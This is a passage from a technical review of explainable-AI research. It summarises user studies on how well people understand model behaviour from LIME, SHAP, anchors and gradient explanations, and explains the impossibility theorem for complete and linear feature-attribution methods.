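Anchors also have an advantage in this scoring, because people who answer only the easy questions get a high percentage right. Multiplying that percentage by the share of questions answered gives roughly the share of all questions that students answered correctly, which was higher with LIME than with anchors in all six comparisons. After one explanation in the income task, it was 61% with LIME and 43% with the anchor. But the LIME group also got 28% of the questions wrong, while the anchor group got none wrong. Anchors are clearly better if a wrong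 prediction is much worse than a missing one, but not if the two are equally bad.

The study can't show for certain that students applied the weights to inputs where the weights no longer held. It recorded their answers but not their reasons. It also didn't measure how well each LIME explanation described the model near the input it explained, and explanations that were inaccurate even there could have produced the same results.

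### What changed when everyone had to answer

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, objected that letting people skip questions favours very narrow explanations. In their own study, 32 undergraduates with some training in computer science or statistics had to answer every question. Hase and Bansal also chose the cases so that the model was right on half of them, so students couldn't do well by working out the true answer and assuming that the model agreed.

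Each student took two kinds of test. In the forward simulation test, the student studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and predicted its output for new cases. The student then saw the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the new cases again. In the second test, the student saw an input, the model's output for it and an altered version of the input, and predicted the output for the altered version. The student did this first without an explanation of the original output and then with one. This task is similar to that of a loan applicant who wants to know whether changing something in the application would change the decision.

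The researchers compared five kinds of explanation on two datasets, one of incomes and one of film reviews. Only LIME on the income data showed a clear benefit across both tests. It raised accuracy by 11 points (95% confidence interval about 2 to 20). Anchors raised it by 5 points on the same data, which could be chance. So once people had to answer every question, the results no longer favoured rules over linear weights. On film reviews, LIME raised accuracy by only 1 point.

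The evidence for LIME's benefit is weaker than its p-value of 0.014 suggests, because it came from one of ten combinations tested. A simple correction for ten tests would raise the p-value to 0.14. The other methods may also have had effects that the study was too small to detect.

Two of the film reviews show how linear weights can help or fail. The model rated the first review, "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two", as positive. The altered version replaced "sucks" with "bothers" but kept "funny" and "moment", the words to which LIME had given most of the positive weight. A reader could therefore correctly infer that the rating would stay positive.

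The second review called a film "bittersweet" and "rich with human events". The altered version called it "teary" and "vibrant with devoid events", and the model's rating switched to negative. LIME had listed five words, each with a weight below 0.04, and a baseline of 0.91. The altered version replaced three of those words. According to the weights, removing them would leave a score of at least 0.83, so the rating should have stayed positive. Only 7 of 13 answers were correct after students saw explanations of various kinds.

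Hase and Bansal conclude that LIME failed to find the words the prediction depended on, which would make the explanation wrong. But LIME's weights describe what happens when words are removed, and the altered review also contained new words, such as "devoid". The weights may have been right about removing words but not have covered adding them. The study doesn't show which interpretation is correct.

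The students also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for a prediction. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that people predicted the model's outputs better with explanations they rated higher. Asking users whether a list of weights helps them is therefore a poor substitute for testing how well they can predict the model's outputs.

### Exact coefficients that experts couldn't use

Dervovic and colleagues showed people the real coefficients of a small logistic regression, so the explanations could not be faulty. They invited 101 AI researchers and practitioners at their own company, JPMorgan Chase, and 46 responded. They analysed the answers of the 36 who completed the practice examples and answered more than 35% of the questions.

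In each of six scenarios, participants saw a model's constant and two coefficients, the values of two features, and the model's output. They then had to predict how the output would change if one feature changed by a given amount. For the size of the effect, they could choose about 5, 10, 20 or 30 percentage points, or "don't know".

They answered the same questions about a linearised version of each model, which replaces the S-shaped curve with a straight ramp between 0% and 100%. In the earlier example of Alice and Bob, the coefficient of 1.61 becomes 0.31, so one more unit of the feature adds 31 percentage points to anyone's risk, unless the risk reaches 100%. The researchers didn't tell participants which kind of model they were seeing.

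Participants were slightly better at predicting the direction of the change for the linearised models, by 3 to 16 points (95% confidence interval). They were better at predicting its size by 23 to 50 points, with most answers correct for the linearised models but few for the logistic ones.

Of these studies, this one probably comes closest to testing a linear sensitivity explanation on people. A logistic regression's coefficients are the exact input gradient of its score. Participants had to use them to work out how a realistic change would affect a probability, which even specialists mostly couldn't do.

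Participants usually knew that they couldn't answer the questions about size for the logistic models. "Don't know" was the most common answer, ahead of wrong answers. Dervovic and colleagues' description of the coefficients as misleading therefore fits only the people who gave a wrong answer. Those who answered "don't know" set the coefficients aside because the calculation was too hard. Participants also didn't seem to notice how much better they did with the linearised models. Most said that neither model was easier to use, while 13 preferred the linearised one and one preferred the logistic one.

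The study didn't test whether people would do better with slopes of the probability itself, which would have spared them the conversion from scores to probabilities. But someone who used Alice's slope to predict the effect of one more unit would have chosen "about 10" when the best answer was "about 30".

The linearised models are easier to use because they are different models from the non-linear originals. They turn every risk below about 7% into 0% and every risk above about 93% into 100%, so a bank could not use them to distinguish a 97% risk from a 99.99% one.

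### Local and global linear explanations

A local linear explanation gives each word or feature a new weight for every input, while a global one gives it a single weight that applies to all inputs. Global weights often describe a non-linear model more crudely, but users don't have to guess which inputs they apply to.

Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, compared BERT, a neural network for text, with a logistic regression in a study of 173 people recruited online. The participants worked with models that classify hotel reviews as genuine or fake. People get this task right only about 60% of the time, so they have few useful intuitions about it.

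For each review, participants first guessed the model's output. They then had three minutes to edit the review so that the model became less confident, without changing what the review said about the stay. They could see the model's confidence change as they typed. Each person worked on 20 training reviews, which highlighted the words an explanation scored highly, and 10 test reviews without highlights. A control group could also edit the reviews but never saw highlights.

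For BERT, some groups saw local explanations from LIME or Integrated Gradients. Another group saw the weights of a linear "student" model that the researchers had trained to imitate BERT. The student's predictions matched BERT's on 88% of a large set of other reviews. The last group saw those weights and the 20 words most strongly associated with each class in the student model.

| Explanation during training | Correct guesses of BERT's output | Confidence drop, training reviews | Confidence drop, test reviews | Test reviews that changed class |
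|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 10.7 points | 9.2 points | 12.4% |
| LIME | 56.4% | 10.2 points | 6.1 points | 7.7% |
| Integrated Gradients | 56.6% | 16.5 points | 10.4 points | 13.6% |
| Student's weights | 60.5% | 22.6 points | 14.9 points | 21.3% |
| Student's weights and word lists | 55.7% | 29.9 points | 23.6 points | 31.6% |

No explanation clearly helped people guess BERT's output. But the group with the weights and word lists was better than the control group at lowering BERT's confidence, even in test reviews without highlights. The gain was 14 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 9 to 20. The weights alone gave a 5-point gain on the test reviews, but the interval ran from −0.7 to 10.7, so the lists may account for much of the benefit.

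Editing is easier than predicting, because people can lower the model's confidence by changing only a few influential words. To predict the output, they have to weigh all the words in the review against each other.

The researchers recorded every edit, so they could check whether people were ignoring the highlights. If people had chosen words at random, about 20% of their edits would have fallen on the top fifth of highlighted words. In the LIME group, 67% of the first words people replaced were in that top fifth, compared with 51% for Integrated Gradients and 47% for the student's weights. The LIME group benefited least from its explanations even though it followed them most closely.

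LIME didn't help people even on the reviews it was explaining, so applying its weights to other reviews can't be the only reason they failed. Either the weights didn't describe BERT correctly, or they correctly described the effect of deleting words but not of replacing them. Integrated Gradients did help people edit the reviews it was explaining but gave no clear benefit on the test reviews, as one would expect from a local explanation that is correct but doesn't apply to other reviews.

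Forgetting could also explain that result, since participants couldn't see the highlights during the test. They had to remember the student model's weights too, but each word has the same weight in every review, so they had seen the same weights repeatedly. The study can't separate the effect of that repetition from the benefit of weights that apply to every review.

The logistic regression is a useful comparison because its coefficients are global and exact. With them, participants changed the model's classification of 37% of the training reviews, compared with 8% in the control group. On the test reviews, the figures were 16% and 15%. Participants also guessed the model's output about as accurately with the coefficients (54.5%) as without them (53.1%). Arora and colleagues mention an earlier study of house-price models in which people could predict the output of a linear model with two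 features but not of one with eight. Even exact weights may be of little use for predicting the output when people have to add them up over a whole review.

A later study suggests that global weights help most when the model is nearly linear. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 340 people to predict the outputs of two neural networks, one that rated wines and one that classified mushrooms as edible or poisonous. Some participants saw a single set of weights that approximated the whole network, some saw a decision tree, and some saw both. Weights helped most with the wines, where the features had roughly linear effects, while the tree's rules helped most with the mushrooms, where the effects were less linear.

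The two datasets differ in other ways, so this result doesn't prove that non-linearity made the weights less useful. It may help explain why earlier comparisons, which used different data and tasks, disagreed about whether rules or weights are better. Participants also found it harder to change one feature so that the prediction switched than to predict an output, and an applicant who has been refused faces the harder task.

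### Explanations with known errors

Researchers need to control how wrong an explanation is to find out how much its errors matter. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* that earlier experiments compared correct explanations only with clearly wrong ones. Those experiments also used tasks, such as recognising birds, in which people could rely on their own judgement.

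Baer and colleagues used meaningless curves instead. Each curve was a random series of ups and downs, with a peak added somewhere for class A or a dip for class B. The random series contained peaks and dips of similar size, so participants needed a heatmap to find the added one. A fully correct heatmap highlighted the added peak or dip. In the other conditions, they shifted the highlight sideways so that it overlapped the correct region by 85%, 70% or 55%.

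Two hundred people with at least a bachelor's degree took part, each assigned to one level of correctness. Participants practiced on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the class of 20 more without it. Random guessing would get 50% right. Participants also described the pattern they thought the AI was using.

| Correctness of heatmap | Average accuracy | Participants who described the right pattern |
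|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Participants' accuracy was clearly lower when the heatmap was 70% correct than when it was 100% correct. The difference between 85% and 100% could be due to chance, and making the heatmap worse than 70% had little further effect. The researchers suggest a threshold somewhere between 70% and 100%, below which errors in the explanation stop most people from learning the pattern. No one in the two lowest groups got more than 75% right.

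Even with a perfect heatmap, 28 of the 51 participants scored below 80%, many of them close to chance. Every curve came with its own correct heatmap, so these participants couldn't have been misled by a wrong explanation or applied one to the wrong case. They must have ignored the heatmaps or not understood how to use them. When asked about the pattern, 23 people across all four groups described only the coloured regions and didn't mention the shape of the curve.

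Participants were also poor judges of their own understanding. In the 55% group, where predictions were barely better than chance, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% in the group with perfect heatmaps.

The study had no group without heatmaps, so it can't show whether a poor explanation is worse than none. Its results also don't apply directly to gradients, because it tested heatmaps that partly highlighted the wrong place, not how far people can safely extrapolate from a correct slope.

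### Placebo explanations

In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) tested whether people benefit from explanations by giving fake ones to some of their 796 participants, who were recruited online. Participants saw bar charts of feature scores for two models that predict the price of Airbnb listings in New York, one trained on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings. They had to pick the model that would be more accurate.

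Some participants saw SHAP scores, some saw the weights of one of two kinds of linear model (ridge and lasso regression), and some saw random numbers. Half worked with 19 numeric features, and the rest with eight additional features, most of them categories. These are the percentages of correct choices:

| Scores shown | Numeric features only | With additional features |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 49.5 | 60.2 |
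| Ridge weights | 55.1 | 46.7 |
| Lasso weights | 54.1 | 54.3 |
| SHAP | 52.6 | 69.5 |

With the additional features, people who saw SHAP scores did 9 points better than people who saw random scores, which supports SHAP. With numeric features only, the gap was 3 points.

People who saw random scores with the additional features were right 60% of the time. Dinu and colleagues suspect that these participants picked the model with the smaller error on the listing shown, which was the right choice for six of the ten listings. Without this placebo group, readers might have compared every result with 50% and overestimated what people learned from the scores.

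People who saw ridge weights with the additional features were right less than half the time and did worse than the placebo group, which saw made-up scores. The CLUE study instead compared explanations with randomly chosen real examples. The ridge weights described the model exactly, but the ridge study didn't record how people used them. Judging which model is more accurate is also a different skill from predicting what a model will do.

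Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, included a similar control in a study of images. They asked 320 members of the public to decide whether a network's label for a picture was right. Everyone saw the label and the network's confidence in it. Some also saw a heatmap from GradCAM, which uses gradients inside the network, or from Extremal Perturbation, which looks for the pixels that best preserve the network's score. Others saw a heatmap from a separate program that highlights the main object in a picture without using the network. Another group saw the three most similar training images with the same label.

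| Shown with the confidence | Everyday categories | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| GradCAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heatmap of the main object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On pictures from everyday categories, people did best when they saw similar training images, and no heatmap clearly beat the others. On dog breeds, people who saw Extremal Perturbation or similar images did significantly worse than people who saw only the model's confidence. In a smaller test with 11 AI experts, similar images were also more useful than GradCAM on everyday categories.

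The pictures in this study were much harder than usual. The network had mislabelled two thirds of them, half of those because the researchers had altered them to fool it. When Nguyen and colleagues left out the altered pictures and weighted the rest by how often they occur in practice, heatmaps looked better. On everyday categories, people reached 85% accuracy with only the network's confidence and up to 89% with a heatmap, compared with 81% for the network alone. But the heatmap that ignored the network also did well, so people may have benefited from having the object pointed out rather than from learning anything about the network.

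### How people reason from attributions

In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) studied how people use feature scores. They first asked 20 students to think aloud while predicting a model's outputs. The students saw either signed scores, which show whether each feature counts for or against a prediction, or only the sizes of the scores that supported the prediction.

With signed scores, all the students added up the bars in favour of each class and chose the class with the larger total. Without signs, some looked for earlier cases with similar values for the most important features, and others tried to work out the missing signs from memory. A few looked for patterns in the scores alone, which doesn't work well because a feature's effect depends on its value. Some gave up on the explanation. One said that when they relied on the scores, "sometimes it was wrong anyway".

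The researchers then tested 335 people online, each with one of three datasets. The participants practised on 20 cases and predicted the model's output for other cases, both with and without explanations on screen. A control group never saw explanations. The table shows the percentages of correct predictions.

| Dataset and method | Control group | Signed scores on screen | Signed scores removed | Unsigned scores on screen | Unsigned scores removed |
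|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (LIME) | 68.4 | 85.8 | 79.7 | 80.1 | 73.7 |
| Forest type (SHAP) | 58.0 | 94.7 | 56.6 | 61.7 | 58.6 |
| Wine quality (LIME) | 61.3 | 83.8 | 66.7 | 65.4 | 69.1 |

Signed scores helped people a great deal on all three datasets while the scores were visible. This is the largest benefit any of these studies found from feature attributions, and it qualifies the negative results of 2020 and 2021. Those studies mostly removed the explanations before testing people or used text, which has many more features to keep track of.

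Part of the benefit comes from the task itself, because SHAP scores meet the completeness axiom and a person can add up the bars to get the prediction without understanding the model. Hase and Bansal had removed explanations from their forward simulation test for this reason. The difference was clearest in the forest data, where people were right 95% of the time with signed scores on screen, but no more often than the control group without them.

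On the income and wine data, participants who had practised with explanations did better than the control group even after the explanations were removed, which suggests that some of them learned something lasting. But in the paper's statistical tables, only one of the six such comparisons was significant, for unsigned scores on the wine data.

To estimate how many people ignored the explanations, the researchers built a computer model of each strategy and checked which one best matched each person's answers. With unsigned scores, between 22% and 35% of test sessions best matched a strategy that ignored the scores. When people practised with signed scores that were then removed, only 32% to 65% of sessions matched the adding-up strategy, and in the rest people seemed to rely on the feature values alone. These figures are less direct than a record of people's edits, since each rests on a few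 yes-or-no answers and on the strategies the researchers chose to model. They still suggest that a sizeable minority of people make no use of scores without signs, which matters for saliency maps that show only the size of each slope.

### Simulated people and plain gradients

The *CoAX* paper also compares input gradients with SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients, and ranks input gradients last. Bin Rawshan and colleagues ran this comparison on 100 virtual participants per condition instead of people, using the strategies and memory limits they had estimated from the human data. They present such results as hypotheses for later studies with people.

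Gradients rank low largely because the virtual participants treat signed scores as contributions and add them up. This works for SHAP and Integrated Gradients, but the sum of slopes doesn't have to mean anything. In the loan example, the negative slope for debt is always twice the size of the positive slope for income, so their sum is negative for every applicant. A virtual participant who added them up would always predict a default, even for the reference applicant, whose probability of repayment is 95.3%.

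Real people might also make the mistake of adding slopes, because a bar chart of slopes doesn't show that the bars shouldn't be added. The slopes would describe the model correctly, but people would be using them to answer a question about contributions. However, the human participants in *CoAX* saw only LIME and SHAP scores, which are sensible to add up. They might have found a different strategy if the totals had kept giving the wrong answer during practice.

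Nguyen and colleagues planned to test plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and SHAP with people on image tasks, but dropped all three after a pilot study because the heatmaps were too noisy to be useful. The main study therefore used only methods that produce smoother pictures, and its results for GradCAM can't be taken as results for plain gradients.

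## The theorem on random guessing and what it says of gradients

More practice or clearer charts might have helped some of the many participants in those studies who made poor use of feature scores. But for some questions no amount of skill would help, because the scores don't contain the answer. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) proved this for SHAP, Integrated Gradients and every other method that meets the same two axioms.

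The theorem shows that feature attributions are no better than random guessing in the worst case, though people often cite it as if this were true in general. It doesn't cover the plain gradient. It is also unrelated to the random examples in the CLUE study, which were real cases with correct labels.

### A user's question as a test

Bilodeau and colleagues start from what a user wants to find out. Someone who was refused a loan may want to know whether a higher income would raise or lower the chance of approval. Researchers call this algorithmic recourse. A developer may want to know whether an image classifier relies on a spurious feature, such as a watermark.

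Both questions are about how the model behaves when feature j takes values other than its current one, within some distance δ that matters to the user:

xⱼ − δ ≤ x′ⱼ ≤ xⱼ + δ

The loan applicant wants to know whether the output rises or falls over this range, and the developer wants to know whether it varies at all.

We can treat either question as a statistical test. For the watermark, the null hypothesis is that the output is constant over the range, and the alternative is that it varies significantly. The user looks at the attributions and either keeps the null hypothesis or rejects it. Two probabilities describe how well the user does:

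- **Specificity** is the probability of keeping the null hypothesis when it is true.
- **Sensitivity** is the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when it is false.

Sensitivity in this sense is unrelated to the slopes in a sensitivity explanation, and also to the requirement that Sundararajan and colleagues call Sensitivity.

A perfect test has a specificity and a sensitivity of 1. Now imagine a user who ignores the attributions and rejects the null hypothesis whenever a biased coin lands heads. If the coin lands heads 70% of the time, the sensitivity is 0.7 and the specificity is 0.3. With any other coin, the two would still add up to 1, so Bilodeau and colleagues define random guessing as

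specificity = 1 − sensitivity

This definition also covers a user who always gives the same answer. Someone who says "constant" every time has a specificity of 1 and a sensitivity of 0.

The Local Sensitivity group's score of 0.135 in the CLUE study is the sum of these two quantities minus 1, averaged over students and questions. The theorem instead concerns the worst case over all the models a user might face. Write Φ(f) for the attributions that a method gives for model f, and h(Φ(f)) for the probability that a user who sees them rejects the null hypothesis. Then

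specificity = the lowest value of 1 − h(Φ(f)) among models for which the null hypothesis is true

sensitivity = the lowest value of h(Φ(f)) among models for which it is false

### The two axioms

The theorem applies to methods that meet the completeness axiom and the linearity axiom. Completeness fixes what the attributions add up to:

Σⱼ Φⱼ(f) = f(x) − E[f(X)]

Here X is an input drawn from the baseline, which can be a single reference case or a whole population, and E is the average over the baseline.

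The linearity axiom concerns models that are a sum of one-feature functions, f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + f_d(x_d). For such a model, the attribution for feature j must be the one that the method would give if fⱼ were the whole model:

Φⱼ(f) = Φ(fⱼ)

The name is confusing because a method can satisfy this axiom without using a linear approximation. The functions f₁, …, f_d can be arbitrarily curved.

Integrated Gradients meets both axioms. Its formula is

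Φⱼ(f) = E[(xⱼ − Xⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂ⱼf(X + α(x − X)) dα]

where ∂ⱼf is the slope for feature j. The integral is the average slope on the way from the baseline input to x, and the factor in front is the distance that the feature travels.

Together, the axioms leave a method no freedom when a model is a sum of one-feature functions. Linearity lets us treat each fⱼ as a model with a single feature, and completeness then fixes that feature's attribution, because there are no others to share the total with:

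Φⱼ(f) = fⱼ(xⱼ) − E[fⱼ(Xⱼ)]

SHAP and Integrated Gradients therefore give identical attributions for these models. The attributions depend on the function's value at the input and its average over the baseline, but not on how the function behaves near the input, which is what both users wanted to know.

### Opposite models with the same attribution

Suppose a lender's model uses only income. An applicant who earns 40 thousand dollars gets an output of 50%. The baseline is a single reference applicant who earns 60 thousand. The applicant wants to know what would happen at incomes between 35 and 45 thousand, so δ is 5. The lender might be using any of the five models below, each of which is linear between the incomes shown.

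| Model | Output at 35 | Output at 40 | Output at 45 | Output at 60 | Attribution to income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 40% | 50% | 60% | 80% | −30 points |
| Falling | 60% | 50% | 40% | 80% | −30 points |
| Flat | 50% | 50% | 50% | 80% | −30 points |
| Rising, then down to 20% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 20% | +30 points |
| Rising, then down to 50% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 50% | 0 points |

The attribution is the output at $40,000 minus the output at $60,000. Integrated Gradients gives the first three models the same attribution, −30 points, because their average slope between those two values is 1.5 points per thousand dollars. Yet an extra $5,000 would raise the output by 10 points under the rising model, lower it by 10 under the falling one and leave it unchanged under the flat one.

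The last two models are identical to the rising model throughout the range that matters to the applicant, but their attributions are +30 and 0. The zero is especially misleading because a user might infer that the model doesn't use the feature near this input, and therefore that changing the feature slightly would have no effect. The second conclusion would follow from the first, but a zero attribution doesn't establish that the model ignores the feature near this input.

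The theorem follows from the first two rows. Let the null hypothesis be that the output rises with income, and let q be the probability that a user who sees an attribution of −30 rejects it. The rising model satisfies the null hypothesis, so the specificity is at most 1 − q. The falling model doesn't, so the sensitivity is at most q. Adding the two gives

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

which is no better than a coin. A cleverer rule for reading the attributions would only change q. Knowing the model's output for the applicant wouldn't help either, since it is 50% in both cases.

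A defender of SHAP might suspect that only bizarre models cause this problem. But each of the first two needs just a straight line and one ReLU. With x as income in thousands and the output in percent, the formulas are

rising: 40 + 2(x − 35) − (2/3) × ReLU(x − 45)

falling: 60 − 2(x − 35) + (14/3) × ReLU(x − 45)

Bilodeau and colleagues make the same point in general terms: for every model that a test gets right, there is an equally simple one that it gets wrong.

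### What the proof assumes

The theorem requires that the lender be able to use models with bends in them. Formally, Bilodeau and colleagues require that the class of possible models can represent piecewise linear functions, as ordinary ReLU networks can. If the applicant knew that the model was a straight line in income, an attribution of −30 would settle the question, because the output would have to rise by 30 points over 20 thousand dollars, which is 1.5 points per thousand everywhere.

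The baseline must also reach outside the range that the user asks about. Suppose the reference applicant earned 43 thousand instead of 60. The attribution would be 50 − 56 = −6 points for the rising model and 50 − 44 = +6 for the falling one, so the user could get the right answer from its sign. With a baseline outside the range, we can choose any behaviour near the applicant and still give the attribution any value we like by changing the model outside the range.

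If only some of the baseline lies outside the range, the bend has to be larger. When a tenth of the baseline applicants have incomes outside it, changing the output for all of them by 50 points moves the attribution by only 5. A model that outputs an unlimited score can always bend enough, but one that outputs a probability has to stay between 0% and 100%, so some attributions are impossible for it. The argument only requires one attribution shared by two models with opposite behaviour.

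Finally, the user has the attributions for only one case. The attribution for someone who earns 45 thousand would be −20 under the rising model and −40 under the falling one, so an applicant who could also see it would learn the direction by comparing it with −30. But this works only because the difference between the two attributions equals the difference between the two outputs, so the applicant could have compared the outputs instead. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend repeated evaluation of the model as the alternative.

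The theorem is about what a model would do if the case in front of it were different. It doesn't address how the gap between an output and the baseline divides among the features, which is the question complete methods are designed to answer. It also doesn't conflict with the *CoAX* result on forest types, where people could add up SHAP scores to work out the model's output for the case they were shown.

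### What follows for the gradient

The plain gradient satisfies the linearity axiom because the slope of a sum of one-feature functions with respect to feature j is the slope of fⱼ. It fails completeness because the slopes don't have to add up to the difference between the output and the baseline. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to gradients, and it is a mistake to cite it against them.

In the example, the gradient correctly distinguishes the three models. At an income of 40 thousand, it is +2 points per thousand for the rising model, −2 for the falling one and 0 for the flat one, regardless of how the models behave at 60 thousand. Bilodeau and colleagues describe the gradient as easy to compute but very local. They also prove that, for small enough changes, the gradient gives the correct answer where complete and linear methods can fail.

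How small δ must be depends on the model. The proof takes one model and uses its derivative at the input to choose δ. If the slope isn't zero, the definition of a derivative guarantees that the output moves in the direction of the slope within some distance of the input. But the same distance may not work for another model, and users usually have a particular change in mind before they see any explanation.

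The two lenders from the discussion of curvature report the same slope for debt, but repaying $500 raises the probability at the first lender and lowers it at the second. A user who has only the slope for debt must give the same answer in both cases, so as with the rising and falling models, specificity and sensitivity add up to at most 1. If δ is fixed at $500 and the models can be arbitrarily curved, the gradient is also no better than guessing in the worst case.

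With a curvature bound, the user doesn't need to know which model the lender uses before choosing what repayment to ask about. If every model in the class is no more curved than the first lender's and has at least as steep a slope for debt, the slope has the right sign for any repayment this applicant could make. So the proposition supports the gradient for a user who knows such a bound, or who can ask about a change small enough for the model. The applicant asking about $500 doesn't know a bound and can't shrink the repayment to suit the model.

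A gradient of zero is a separate problem in the watermark task. In the one-feature example of saturation, the output levels off at x = 1. The zero gradient at x = 2 correctly indicates a constant output for any δ below 1, but for a larger δ the output varies and the gradient is still zero.

### Worst cases and trained networks

The worst-case theorem establishes that misleading models exist, but models are not normally trained to defeat SHAP, so ordinary training may rarely produce them.

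Averaging over models doesn't remove the problem by itself. Suppose that among lenders whose model gives our applicant an attribution of −30, half use the rising model and half use the falling one. Any rule for reading −30 will then be right half the time on average. If nine in ten use the rising model, a user who answers "rising" will be right 90% of the time, but the user can't learn the nine-in-ten figure from the attribution. If nine in ten lenders use the rising model whatever the attribution is, the user could do equally well without seeing one. Attributions help on average only if models with different attributions also tend to behave differently near the input. Whether they do depends on training and data, so a worst-case theorem can't settle it.

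Bilodeau and colleagues therefore ran experiments on trained networks, training ten to high accuracy on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They computed attributions for various features and compared them with how each network's output responded when the feature changed. The question was whether the output increased or decreased in the recourse task, and whether it was flat or varied in the spurious-feature task.

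Specificity and sensitivity in these experiments are proportions of real cases, not worst cases over all possible models. Requiring a more extreme attribution before rejecting the null hypothesis raises specificity but lowers sensitivity, so the researchers plotted pairs of values for each method. Random guessing gives a diagonal line, and a useful method gives points well above it.

Bilodeau and colleagues tested the methods on tasks that included recourse on a wine-quality dataset and detecting spurious features on CIFAR-10. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, which the theorem doesn't cover, sometimes beat guessing on the tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing.

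They also measured plain accuracy, which needs more careful interpretation. If a network's output is flat in 80% of cases, someone who always answers "flat" is right 80% of the time, with a specificity of 1 and a sensitivity of 0. For similar reasons, several tests had accuracies above 50% but were no better than guessing.

These experiments answer much of the objection. The networks were trained for accuracy, not to defeat the explanations, and methods that are both complete and linear still revealed little about local behaviour. The tabular results also fit the theory, since the methods that did better mostly describe the model near the input instead of comparing that input with a distant baseline.

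The theorem does not predict that gradients will fail on images, so the image results need another explanation. Part of it may be that slopes in an image network hold only over a short distance, since Lee and colleagues found that typical images lie close to the border of their linear region. If the experiment changed the images by much more than that distance, gradients would do badly even though they were correct at the input.

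Eight datasets can't show that attributions from trained models are always this poor. The gradients in the toxicity test by Baehrens and colleagues mostly had the right signs, though errors of the kind that cancel in an average over molecules can still make the answer wrong for a single applicant. Given these experiments, anyone who wants to use SHAP or Integrated Gradients to predict the effect of a change should first check that attributions correlate with effects on the model in question.

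### How later papers use the theorem

Some of the literature misstates the result. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, write that Bilodeau and colleagues proved that "completeness and linearity cannot coexist". SHAP and Integrated Gradients satisfy both, which is why the theorem applies to them. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe the result as showing that no method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements, so methods must disagree. The theorem shows nearly the opposite, because on sums of one-feature functions every method that meets the axioms must give the same attribution, and that attribution still fails to reveal what the model does nearby.

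Caraker and colleagues prove a different impossibility result, about ranking features across retrained models. When two features are highly correlated, such as income and the ratio of debt to income, retraining the model with a different random seed can reverse which one SHAP ranks higher. A single ranking used for both models must then be wrong about one of them, unless it declares the features tied. In a survey of 77 public datasets, they found unstable rankings in 68%. They call the ranking of such a pair a coin flip, but the randomness comes from training, whereas in the theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues the model is fixed and the user guesses.

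Other researchers have responded with new methods. Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues (2025) blame SHAP's reliance on distant inputs and propose *VARSHAP*, which replaces SHAP's baseline with small random changes around the case being explained. VARSHAP scores a feature by how much fixing it reduces the variance of the model's output under those changes. They report that it is resilient to changes in the model's behaviour away from that case and that it outperforms SHAP and LIME.

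This addresses the assumption about the baseline, though not perfectly. The random changes follow a normal distribution, which has no outer limit, so a drastic enough bend far away can still affect the variance. VARSHAP also has a drawback for loan applicants, who can't use it to find out whether to earn more or less. In a linear model, its score for a feature is minus the feature's squared weight times the variance of the random changes, so slopes of +2 and −2 get the same score. The method can still help a developer find out whether a watermark matters.

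Another response is to use a method that doesn't satisfy the axioms. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) scores the internal parts of language models with a method that it shows is neither complete nor linear. The method uses only comparisons between scores, so adding the same constant to all of them changes their sum but not what the method computes. When the method is run on a single part, the score stays at its starting value of zero, so linearity would force every score to be zero. The theorem therefore doesn't cover this method, but that alone is no evidence that its scores predict what the model will do.

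*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) keeps a form of linearity but drops completeness as too restrictive. It defines attributions for functions that equal 1 inside a box and 0 outside it, then extends them to models built from these functions. In the simplest version with two features, the attribution for one feature is the model's output averaged over all values of the other. If a lender's model uses only income, the attribution for income is therefore the output itself, which is 50% for the rising, falling and flat models alike. Although the theorem does not apply to this method, the applicant is no better off than with SHAP.

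More useful to the applicant is what Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove about methods that keep the axioms. They consider methods that are complete with respect to one baseline input x′, obey a linearity axiom that covers sums of any functions, and give zero to features the model never uses. On a smooth model, the attribution for each feature must equal

slope × (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) + a remainder

where the remainder comes from the model's curvature. If the model doesn't bend, the attribution is just the slope times the distance from the baseline, and the user can recover the slope by dividing.

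With one feature, we can work out how closely an attribution lets us estimate the slope when the curvature is small but not zero. In the lender's logistic regression, with debt held at 15 thousand, the probability is 50% at an income of 40 thousand and 73.1% at 50 thousand. Compared with an income of 50 thousand, an applicant earning 40 thousand therefore has an income attribution of −23.1 points, an average of 2.31 points per thousand dollars. The curvature bound means that the slope changes by at most about 0.1 points per thousand for each thousand dollars of income. Over a distance of 10 thousand, the slope at the applicant's income can differ from the average by at most half of 10 times that bound, or about 0.5 points per thousand. An applicant who knew the bound could conclude that the slope is between 1.8 and 2.8, and it is 2.5. The rising and falling models can share an attribution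 only because they bend sharply at 45 thousand.

The guarantee is much weaker when there are many features. Taimeskhanov and Garreau's bound on the combined size of the remainders is half the number of features, times the largest curvature, times a constant that measures how strongly the method reacts to changes in the model. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 pixel values, that is 1,536 times the largest curvature, times the constant, so the model's curvature would have to be close to zero for the bound to guarantee anything about a single pixel.

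## When a gradient tells a user anything about a model

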